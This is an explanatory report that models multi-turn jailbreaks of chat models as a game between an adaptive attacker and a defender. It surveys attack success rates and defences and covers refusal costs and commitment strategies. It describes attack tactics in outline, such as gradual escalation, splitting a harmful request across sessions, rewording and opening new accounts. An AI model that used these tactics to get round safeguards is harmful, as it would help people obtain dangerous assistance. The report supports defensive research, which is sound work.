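# Multi-turn jailbreaking as a repeated game between an adaptive attacker and a defender

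## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and which ideas from game theory describe it?

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that makes a language model give help its developer meant it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, sends several messages and can read each reply before choosing the next one. The usual target is a chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the help sought can range from a harassing letter to instructions for a chemical weapon. Most research on the subject consists of running attacks against models and counting how many succeed. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. It can also be used to describe these attacks, as a game between an attacker who adapts and a developer who sets the rules for refusing.

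In this report, a turn is one message and its reply, a session is one conversation, and an account is one identity, which can open many sessions.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further, with examples and with feedback on its answers, until it tends to decline certain kinds of request. The model may still answer a request that it would decline if asked plainly, when the wording or the preceding conversation is unlike anything in the training examples.

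Developers therefore put separate programs around the model. An input classifier reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Both can miss a meaning that is clear only when the question and answer are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past an earlier pair of classifiers at the AI company Anthropic, partly with answers that looked harmless without the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Human attackers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new classifier. The new rate is about half the old one, but two weaknesses are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

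Monitoring conversations after the fact adds a slower layer of defense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of misuse, and says that accounts assessed as higher risk face stricter limits. Much of the refusing can happen outside the model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. The two products have identical weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable, which is on general release, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organizations can get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed.

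An attacker often cannot tell which layer of a system refused a request, so we can treat the model, its filters, its monitors and its account rules as a single player, the defender. The defender's refusal policy is its rule for choosing an answer, a refusal or something in between, based on what it has seen so far. The choice may be partly random. The policy will sometimes refuse users who have no harmful purpose, which is called over-refusal. For example, Anthropic expects Fable's classifiers to keep blocking some benign requests.

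### What changes when the attempt takes several turns

A single-message attack must fit its whole argument into one message, but in a conversation the model answers each message in light of all the earlier ones and its own replies. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where q_t is the new message, r_t the reply, M the model and H_{t−1} the record of the conversation so far. The attacker writes half of that record and influences the other half. The attacker can therefore pursue a harmful aim through a series of messages that each look harmless alone. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test attacks, reports that messages which seem benign alone worked as jailbreaks inside a longer dialogue, and that success rose with the number of turns. Its single-turn comparison used prompts from a different generator, so the number of turns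 may not explain the whole difference between single-turn and multi-turn success.

The attacker also sees the replies. Zhang and colleagues compared five published attack methods under equal limits. Two of them write each message after reading the conversation so far, and the other three plan their messages in advance. The two that read the conversation did best on all four target models. The methods also differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that even a refusal is useful to an attacker.

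An attacker can also try repeatedly by rewording a request, going back to an earlier point, opening a new session or signing up under another name. The query budget is the number of attempts or turns allowed. Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals or attempts that succeed under a stated budget. A larger budget can raise the ASR substantially. Against GPT-5, the X-Teaming method reached 57% of its goals with up to 50 exchanges and 32% with at most ten and no restarts. Another method, Crescendo, stayed near 25% in both cases.

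### Human attackers in 2024

Developers used to test their defences mainly with automated attacks limited to a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used experienced human testers to attack four research defences for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each tester had a chat window, no view of the model's internals, and 30 minutes to extract an answer to a harmful request. The 240 requests came from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Up to three people could try the same request independently, and an attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then the model GPT-4o judged the answer harmful.

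| Defence | Best single automated attack | All automated attacks combined | Human, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The paper's headline claim, an ASR above 70% against defences that report single-digit rates, fits LAT and CYGNET but not the other two. CYGNET's zeros come from its developers' own paper, since Li, Han and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on it. Nearly 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. But the comparison replaces programs with people, one turn with many, and computing steps with minutes, all at once. The researchers warn against reading it as one-to-one, and it does not show how much of the gap is due to turns and how much to human ingenuity. A more durable result is that the defences changed order, since CYGNET looked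 stronger than RR against programs but proved weaker against people.

The 70% figure is now out of date. When Zhang and colleagues gave every attack the same budget and required three automated judges to agree on each success, all five methods succeeded less often against GPT-5 than against the older GPT-4o. Crescendo's success rate fell from 67% to 18%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's greater resistance extends to longer interactions, but the overview gives no figure.

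### The attacker's loop

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and reduced them to one loop. The attacker begins with a target and a plan. At each turn the attacker revises the plan using the record so far, writes the next message, receives a reply and adds both to the record. A judge then scores the result against the target. The attack succeeds at the first turn t ≤ N at which the score s_t reaches a threshold τ, and fails if the turn budget N runs out first. The researcher supplies the judge, which is separate from any monitor that the defender operates.

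An attacker may run several conversations in parallel and use what they learn from one to steer the others. They may also split the target request into harmless-looking parts, ask for each in a separate session and combine the answers. The defender would then have to examine linked sessions together, as well as single turns and whole sessions.

Planning seems to matter, not only the number of tries. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared a direct request, the same request repeated with small rewordings, and a gradual approach about as long as the repetition. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. Repetition helped surprisingly little. If each retry had been an independent draw at the first-try rate, a single retry would have raised GPT-4o's rate to about 23% (1 − 0.88²). Presumably a model that refuses a request once will mostly refuse near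 copies of it too, so the attacker does better by changing the approach.

A second experiment, which held the number of turns fixed and changed only the order of the preparatory questions, gave more mixed results. On Llama-3, a rising order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for repeated mild questions and 48% for a random order. But on two older Vicuna models, repeated mild questions did just as well as the rising order.

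### Players, strategies and payoffs

In the loop just described, only the attacker makes choices, and the model is a fixed source of replies. A game has at least two parties who make choices, called players. A strategy is a player's complete plan for what to do in every situation that could come up. The attacker's strategy specifies what to send after any possible conversation history, and the defender's strategy is a refusal policy. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

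As an invented example, suppose the defender can closely check either single messages or whole conversations, but not both. The attacker can make the whole attack in one disguised message or build it up gradually over several. The entries give the attacker's chance of success.

| | Attacker: one disguised message | Attacker: gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Defender: scrutinize messages | 10% | 70% |
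| Defender: scrutinize conversations | 50% | 30% |

Let the attacker want this chance as high as possible and the defender want it as low as possible, with neither caring about anything else. One side's gain is then exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. (Real developers do care about something else, namely their ordinary users, so this is a simplification.)

A best response is the strategy that serves a player best against a given strategy of the other player. If the defender scrutinizes messages, the attacker's best response is the gradual conversation, at 70%. The defender's best response to that is to scrutinize conversations, which lowers the figure to 30%. The attacker then does better to switch to the single message, at 50%, and the defender does better to return to scrutinizing messages, which starts the cycle again. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies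 in which each is a best response to the other. This game has none if each player must choose one strategy and always use it.

The game has an equilibrium if both sides may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Suppose the defender scrutinizes messages with probability p and conversations otherwise. The single message then succeeds with a chance, in percent, of 10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p, and the gradual conversation with 70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 40p. The attacker will choose the approach with the higher chance, so the defender wants to make that higher chance as low as possible. It is lowest when the two are equal, at p = 1/4, where both are 40%. A similar calculation shows that the attacker can secure 40%, whatever the defender does, by choosing each approach half the time.

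This 40% is the minimax value of the game, which is the lowest success rate to which the defender can hold an attacker who best-responds, and also the highest the attacker can guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. John Nash showed in 1950 that every finite game, zero-sum or not, has at least one equilibrium if players can mix. The defender gains from mixing because the best fixed scrutiny would have allowed a 50% success rate. This gain depends on the attacker not knowing the result of the draw, but the attacker's knowing the odds does not hurt the defender in this game. In games that are not zero-sum, it can matter who commits first. The outcome when a leader commits first and an informed follower best-responds is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

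The table covers a single encounter. In a repeated game, the players meet more than once and can base their choices on what happened before, as an attacker can on the fifth turn of a session or in the fifth session.

The example also shows why one fixed attack success rate cannot describe a defence against an opponent who reacts. A pump that fails in 10% of trials will fail in about 10% of similar uses, because the uses don't depend on the trial results. A laboratory that tests the message-scrutinizing defender only with disguised single messages will correctly measure a 10% attack success rate, but an attacker who learns this will switch to gradual conversations and succeed 70% of the time. Each rate applies only to a particular pair of attacker and defender strategies. The LAT row of the 2024 results shows the same pattern, with attack success rates of 5.8% for the best program and 75.4%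 for people.

An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt using earlier replies and what is known about the defence, and will look for the worst entry in the defender's row. Each attack a tester tries gives only a lower bound on that entry. The minimax value is safer to quote than any single entry, but it covers only the strategies that have been listed. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. In the example, if someone finds a method that succeeds 60% of the time against either kind of scrutiny, the value of the game rises from 40% to 60% even though the defender has changed nothing.

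## What does each side want, and why is refusing everything not the solution?

The game between scrutinizing messages and scrutinizing conversations had two players, and only the attacker's chance of success was at stake. A fuller model must also include benign users, who far outnumber attackers. They are not strategic players, because they don't plan against anybody. But the defender cannot reliably tell them from attackers, so any refusal policy affects both.

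*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models the interaction as a game of N turns. Each user has a type, malicious or benign, that only the user knows. At each turn, the user sees the whole conversation so far and writes a message, which the defender answers or refuses. A memoryless defender sees only the latest message, while a stateful defender can also use earlier turns or sessions. Harm is a property of the whole transcript, because answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. People who fully coordinate count as one attacker.

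The attacker can read an answer and judge whether it serves their purpose. The defender may discover a successful attack only later, through offline monitoring, or may never discover it. Both sides make choices on four time scales.

| Time scale | The attacker chooses | The defender chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | the next message | to answer, refuse or do something in between |
| Session | to continue, go back or start again | to continue or end the conversation |
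| Account | to keep an identity or open a new one | limits on the account, or its closure |
| Model version | which methods to try on the new version | new training, new filters, new rules |

The developer's rules stay the same within one model version. A fixed rule can still depend on what a user does, such as one that ends any session after a set number of refusals.

### The policy that refuses everybody

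In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025), the defender loses 1 when a jailbreak succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a blocked request and a safe, useful answer give the defender the same payoff. La Malfa and colleagues prove that, with such payoffs, refusing every message is optimal for the defender and forms an equilibrium with any attack, assuming that a conversation made up only of refusals never does harm. The defender's payoff cannot exceed 0, and refusing every message earns 0 against every attacker. The attacker also gets 0 whatever they send, so every attack is a best response. Refusing everything therefore solves this game, even though nobody would use a product that did it.

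Some training methods come with theorems that guarantee safe responses, but a defender that refuses everything satisfies these guarantees as well as a helpful one does. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes Self-RedTeam, which trains one model to play both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. Its theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns zero reward and that unsafe answers earn less. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would send that prompt, and the defender would do better to refuse it. *MAGIC* (2026) reaches a similar guarantee for a game in which the defender moves second and must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends in equilibrium. It also assumes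 that a refusal or another safe fallback is always available.

Multi-turn training can start from the same one-sided objective. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have the attacker maximize a harm score summed over the turns and the defender minimize it, with no term for benign users. They measured helpfulness separately, mostly with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Such tests can miss over-refusal, since a model that solves every mathematics problem may still refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

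One remedy is to include benign requests in the game. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the defender on both harmful and benign requests, rewarding safety on the harmful ones and helpfulness on the benign ones, to prevent what it calls "a degenerate refuse-everything strategy". *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the game is inherently not zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. The paper's attacker is instead rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. That is a sensible opponent for training, but most real attackers have no interest in getting other people's benign requests refused.

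Attack success rate (ASR) alone is not enough to rank defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trained by different methods. Paulus and colleagues' method and the best version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' method both reduced the ASR on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Paulus model answered 81.2% and the Bullwinkel model 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for the original model. However, the Paulus model was safer on two other sets of attacks. Whether that added safety justifies the extra refusals depends on how much harm it does to refuse a harmless request.

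### A price on each mistake

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It explains that unhelpfulness can directly deprive people of useful information and indirectly weaken the case that safety and helpfulness are compatible. It also suggests imagining the same message coming from 1,000 different users and treating the reply more like a policy than a single decision, as the defender in this game has to do.

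The following example uses invented numbers. Of 10,000 users, 1% are malicious, so there are 100 attackers and 9,900 benign users. Each sends one request. The defender loses 1 point for a needless refusal, 50 points for a successful jailbreak, and nothing for a correct decision. We assume for now that every attacker who gets an answer succeeds. The defender then loses 9,900 points by refusing everybody and 100 × 50 = 5,000 points by answering everybody. With these penalties, refusing everybody, which was the optimal policy earlier, is worse than having no defence.

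The defender can do better by using evidence. Let p be the probability that a particular user is malicious, given what the defender has seen. Answering has an expected cost of 50p and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > 1/50,

that is, when the odds of malice exceed 1 to 50. Before any evidence the odds are 1 to 99, so the defender should answer. Evidence changes the odds through Bayes' rule: the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the user is malicious divided by its probability if the user is benign. The defender needs a ratio above 99/50 = 1.98 before a refusal is worth its cost.

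Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attackers and 5% of benign users. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 16, well above the threshold of 1.98. If the defender refuses flagged users, it turns away 495 benign users and lets 20 attackers through, for a total loss of 495 + 1,000 = 1,495. This is much lower than 5,000, even though 86% of the people refused are innocent, which is hard to avoid when the prior odds are low. A defender who refused only users more likely to be malicious than benign would ignore the flag and incur the full loss of 5,000.

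The likelihood ratio also depends on how attackers behave, so the problem is a game, not only a statistical one. Suppose attackers learn to phrase requests so that the monitor flags only 8% of them. The ratio falls to 1.6, and refusing flagged requests now gives a total loss of 495 + 92 × 50 = 5,095, slightly more than answering everybody. Attackers can therefore make refusing flagged requests counterproductive even while the monitor still flags them more often than benign users.

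A gradual attack similarly raises the threshold for refusal. If answering one early question gives an attacker only a tenth of the help needed, and the defender counts only a tenth of the harm at that turn, the harm assigned to a jailbreak there falls from 50 to 5. The defender should then refuse only at odds above 1 to 5, which requires a likelihood ratio of 19.8. A defender who assesses each turn separately in this way can be right about every turn and still provide the whole answer, unless the defender accumulates evidence from earlier turns.

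The threshold depends heavily on counting one jailbreak as 50 needless refusals, and no single weight suits every request. *Claude's Constitution* says that some tasks may be dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could do harm with them. In this example, those thresholds make a jailbreak count for about 1,000 or a million needless refusals. The same document accepts other tasks even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. When the benefits are equal, a jailbreak on such a task counts for less than one needless refusal. In their theory, La Malfa and colleagues require zero harmful transcripts against every malicious type and, subject to that, maximize helpfulness for the worst-off benign type. This gives jailbreaks unlimited weight, which suits requests for help with mass-casualty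 weapons better than low-harm requests, such as one for a rude limerick.

### What the prices imply for measured defences

The same costs give a rough way to judge a published defence. If a share f of benign users meets a needless refusal and a share a of attackers succeeds, the expected cost per user is

0.99f + 0.01 × 50a = 0.99f + 0.5a.

A change in policy is worthwhile only if it lowers the attack success rate by more than 1.98 percentage points for each percentage point of over-refusal it adds. This is the same threshold as before, since extra refusals help only if they fall on attackers more than 1.98 times as often as on benign users.

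La Malfa and colleagues trained defenders against multi-turn attackers. The table gives the average changes in both rates for two open models on two test sets. The last column is an illustration that uses the invented prices, not a finding of the paper.

| Model and test set | Fall in attack success (points) | Rise in benign refusals (points) | Fall per point of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AdvBench | 15.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
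| Qwen, WildJailbreak | 8.1 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemma, AdvBench | 17.4 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak | 5.9 | 10.5 | 0.6 |

With these penalties, the training is a net benefit on AdvBench and a net loss on WildJailbreak. With a jailbreak penalty of 200, the break-even ratio would be about 0.5 and the training would be a net benefit in all four rows. The rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the test requests are a selected sample. The attacker in these measurements was an untrained model, and one that had adapted to the new defender would probably reduce the gains.

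In actual use, a defender can lose much less from refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of production traffic, while the earlier system refused 0.38%. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that needless refusals by the older system frustrated users. If all these refusals were needless, the older system would have had to lower attack success by 0.75 points to offset its refusals in the running example, and the newer one by only 0.1 points.

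### What the attacker wants

The attacker's gain from a successful jailbreak need not equal the defender's loss or even be related to it. A prankster, for example, may gain very little from something that does great damage. Suppose a success is worth G to the attacker, each attempt takes c in time, money or risk, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. An attempt is then worth qG − c on average, so the attacker expects to benefit from trying when q > c/G.

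An attacker who fails can try again. If the attempts are independent and q stays the same, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. An attacker who stops at the first success expects a net gain of

[1 − (1 − q)^n] × (G − c/q).

The second factor has the same sign as qG − c. If the first attempt is worthwhile, the attacker therefore has no reason to stop before succeeding or running out of budget. Otherwise, the attacker should never start. With G = 100, c = 1 and q = 2%, trying is worthwhile, and the attacker's chance of success reaches 50% after about 35 attempts and 95% after 150. In the running example, a defender who lets 2% of attempts through loses only 100 if each of the 100 attackers tries once. If they all continue until they succeed or reach 150 attempts, the defender loses about 4,760, close to the 5,000 lost with no defence.

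Real attempts are probably not independent. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found evidence that success depends more on how deliberately an attacker organizes the intent across turns than on the number of queries, so extra attempts may add less than the formula suggests. An attacker may also conclude from failures that q is lower than they had hoped. But a good attacker learns from replies, which raises q, and automation lowers c. La Malfa and colleagues' trained attackers needed only about 150 to 230 tokens, a few short paragraphs, for a three-turn attack.

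### Why repetition alone changes nothing

A defender who meets an attacker many times does not always gain from remembering past rounds or punishing past attacks. In a standard repeated game, the players face the same stage game in every round, see each other's past moves and care about their average payoff. Complete information means that they also know the stage game, including the payoffs. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, calls the zero-sum case trivial. Each player can use an optimal mixed strategy in every round, regardless of what happened before, and repetition does not change the value.

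In the scrutiny game, the value is a 40% chance of success for the attacker, and this remains the average per round however many rounds the two sides play. If the defender chooses independently each round, scrutinizing messages with probability 1/4 and conversations with probability 3/4, the attacker can expect no more than 40% in any round, whatever has happened before. The attacker can expect at least 40% in every round by choosing independently between the two approaches with equal probability, however much the defender remembers.

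Threats have no effect either, because a defender who already holds the attacker to 40% has nothing worse to threaten. Threats can matter in games that are not zero-sum. In Sorin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A single round ends in mutual defection. With unlimited repetition, each player can promise to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever, and that threat makes cooperation an equilibrium. More generally, the folk theorem says that unlimited repetition can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least the minimax level, the amount the others cannot stop that player from getting. In a zero-sum game, only one pair of payoffs meets this condition, since anything one player gets above the value comes out of the other's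 share.

Memory can still help a defender against an attacker who plays badly. A defender who notices that an attacker always builds up gradually can scrutinize every conversation and hold that attacker to 30%, though a competent attacker would avoid such a predictable pattern.

### Where jailbreaking breaks the assumptions

Four features of jailbreaking take it outside this result.

An attacker who wants a set of instructions may need only one success, so the average over rounds doesn't matter to them. In the scrutiny game, the chance of at least one success in five rounds is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. This makes persistence much more dangerous, but by itself it still gives the defender no use for memory, because the best way to prevent a success over five rounds is to minimize the chance in each round, with the same fresh draw as before.

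Each round of a repeated game starts from the same position, but an attacker who has obtained one useful answer starts the next turn in a stronger position. Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this kind in the early 1950s. They are called stochastic games, and the players' moves affect both the current payoff and the state from which they play next. Suppose that answering a harmless background question raises the chance of a later jailbreak from 10% to 40%. A defender who counts only the harm in the current turn will answer, while one who looks ahead has to weigh the 30-point increase against the chance that a benign user wants the same background. The defender who looks ahead must also keep track of the conversation's state in later turns.

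The user's type is hidden. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the standard model, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed in the 1960s. Chance selects one of two games at the start, only one player learns which, and the two play it repeatedly. In one example, the informed player can win 1 in a round by picking the top row in game A or the bottom row in game B, provided that the opponent picks the matching column. Using the information openly is worth 1/2 in the first round, but the opponent then learns which game they are in and holds the informed player to 0 in every later round. Over a long game, the informed player does better by ignoring the information and choosing rows at random, for an average of 1/4 per round. In another example, the best plan is to reveal the secret only partly, which guarantees an average of 1, while full disclosure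 and complete concealment each guarantee no more than 0.

An attacker faces a similar dilemma. A blunt request makes full use of a session but reveals the attacker's purpose, while a message that any student might send reveals little and obtains little. However, Aumann and Maschler's players have opposed interests in both games, whereas a benign user and the defender both want a good answer. The defender's task is difficult because it must choose one policy for both attackers and benign users, who may send identical messages.

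Attempts and accounts have a cost for the attacker. When the attacker loses c on a failed attempt, the defender does not gain c, so the two payoffs no longer sum to zero and deterrence becomes possible. With G = 100 and c = 1, lowering q from 2% to 0.9% makes the expected payoff of each attempt negative, so a rational attacker who knows the odds stays away. Raising c to 3 while q stays at 2% has the same effect. Closing an account can also punish an attacker who faces an identity cost, which is the cost of returning under a new account. But the defender will sometimes close a benign user's account too, and its loss from doing so can be far larger than the loss of 1 from a needless refusal.

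## What does a defender gain by committing to a policy the attacker can study?

A low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, so a defender can sometimes do better with a policy that outsiders can study than with a secret one. The gain comes from commitment, in which one player (the leader) fixes a strategy before the other (the follower) moves. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives two requirements: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before choosing. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the commitment that gives it the highest payoff, given that the follower will best-respond.

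### Why going first can pay

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the gain with a small game. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower: left | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: upper row | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: lower row | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader will choose the upper row, which gives it one point more than the lower row whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it picks left and gets 1 instead of 0. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 2.

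If the leader commits to the lower row instead, the follower picks right, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains a point by committing to this row, even though the upper row would give it more whichever column the follower picked. The follower would not believe a mere promise to play the lower row, because if it picked right, the leader could switch to the upper row and get 4.

The leader does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If the leader plays each row half the time, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right, so the follower picks right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. This requires that the follower know the odds but not the result of the draw. A follower who saw the result would answer the upper row with left and the lower row with right, and the leader would average 2.5.

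A short calculation added here shows that the leader can do slightly better than the even mixture. Let x be the probability of the upper row. The follower expects x from left and 2(1 − x) from right, so right is at least as good when x ≤ 2/3. If the follower plays right, the leader expects 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x, which within that range is highest at x = 2/3, where it is about 3.67. The follower is indifferent at that point, and the usual definition, called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. This assumption makes little difference here, because the leader can make x slightly smaller than 2/3, so that the follower strictly prefers right, and lose almost nothing.

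But committing so close to x = 2/3 is risky, because if the follower picks left by mistake there, the leader gets only 1.67, less than the 2 available without commitment. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies leaders who plan for such mistakes. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any response that is worse for the follower than its best one by less than some amount δ, and prepares for whichever of these is worst for the leader. In this game, the follower loses 2 − 3x by picking left. With δ = 0.5, the robust choice is the even mixture, so the leader gives up 0.17 points for protection against a follower who is slightly wrong. Jailbreakers will often be slightly wrong, since most of what they know about a defence comes from a limited number of replies.

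### Why the best commitment never hurts

Committing to a single action can be a mistake, like announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. But the leader, the player who commits, never does worse by committing to the best mixed strategy than by playing a Nash equilibrium, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can always commit to their own part of the equilibrium, and the follower's part is still a best response to it, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that even without the assumption about ties, the range of payoffs the leader might get is at least as favourable as the range without commitment.

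In a zero-sum game, commitment neither helps nor hurts, which is why the defender in the scrutiny game lost nothing when the attacker knew the odds.

The best commitment is also fairly easy to compute. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to do it by solving one linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, and the leader then uses the best of these mixtures. Nobody knows a comparably fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

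The problem becomes hard again when the leader faces several types of follower and cannot tell which one is present, as a chatbot's defender does. One approach treats every combination of the types' actions as a single action, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 combinations for ten types with three actions each. Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm, DOBSS, avoids listing these combinations by handling each type's payoffs separately, and it became the core of a scheduling system for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. DOBSS is faster than earlier methods, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

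### Deterrence in the running example

In the running example, refusing flagged requests stops 80 of the 100 attackers, but the defender loses 495 points through needless refusals. The defender also loses 50 points for each successful jailbreak. Suppose a success still earns an attacker 100 points, but each attempt now subtracts 40, perhaps because it requires a new account with a verified identity. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%.

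If the defender enforces the refusals with probability x, an attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8x, which falls below 40% when x exceeds 0.75. If the defender commits to enforcing them slightly more than 75% of the time, all attackers stay away and the defender loses only about 371 points, all from needless refusals.

Without commitment, this outcome would not last. Once the attackers stayed away, the defender could avoid the 371-point loss by no longer enforcing, and the attackers would return. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender still enforces 75% of the time, but about 12 of the 100 attackers try anyway, just enough for enforcement to prevent as much loss as it causes. Commitment reduces the defender's total loss by about 248 points, from about 619, with practically the same rate of refusals, because it changes what the attackers do.

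But deterrence depends on the attacker's costs. If an attempt costs 1 point, as it did originally, attackers will try whenever the chance of success is above 1%. A monitor that misses 20% of attempts therefore cannot deter them, no matter how firmly the defender commits to using it.

### Dividing limited protection among targets

The best-known practical use of commitment is the Stackelberg security game. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, define it as a game between a defender with limited resources and an attacker who picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is covered when attacked and one for each if it isn't. Coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities before choosing.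 The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used such models to schedule patrols and assign marshals to flights.

Suppose a chatbot's developer, the defender, has enough capacity to review only one of two domains of misuse. An unreviewed attack is worth 4 to the attacker in the first domain and 1 in the second. A reviewed attack is worth nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender always reviews the first domain, the attacker switches to the second and gains 1, whereas always reviewing the second lets the attacker gain 4 from the first. The best fixed choice is therefore to review the first domain and lose 1.

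If the defender reviews the first domain with probability c and the second otherwise, the attacker expects 4(1 − c) from the first domain and c from the second. The attacker will choose the domain with the larger expected payoff, so the defender does best by making the two equal. This happens at c = 0.8, where both are 0.8. The defender gains by leaving the more dangerous domain unreviewed a fifth of the time because reviewing the other domain instead reduces what the attacker can expect from it.

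This game is zero-sum, so the improvement from 1 to 0.8 comes from randomizing, and the defender would get it even if the attacker could not see the odds. Commitment can bring a further benefit when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the defender loses 10 instead of 4 from a successful attack on the first domain, and everything else stays the same. The defender can commit to reviewing the first domain slightly more than 80% of the time, which steers the attacker to the second domain and limits the average loss to about 0.8. If the players choose simultaneously, the attacker targets the first domain one time in eleven, and the defender's average loss rises to about 0.91.

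### When the defender does not know who is watching

A defender may not know whether an attacker has studied the policy, and so whether to play a Stackelberg strategy, meant for informed attackers, or a Nash strategy, meant for uninformed ones. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) proves that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The two review domains satisfy this condition because each unit covers only one domain at a time, and in both versions of that example the defender's Nash strategy is the same 80%. The defender also cannot pick the "wrong" Nash equilibrium in these games, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

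The condition fails for air marshals, who have to fly a whole tour, so they cannot protect only the outbound flight. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' counterexamples, the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2, but can only cover the two together. If the defender commits to covering the pair half the time, target 1 stays attractive to the attacker and the defender's payoff is 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender always covers the pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. A developer could face a similar problem with a classifier that screens two domains and cannot be switched off for only one.

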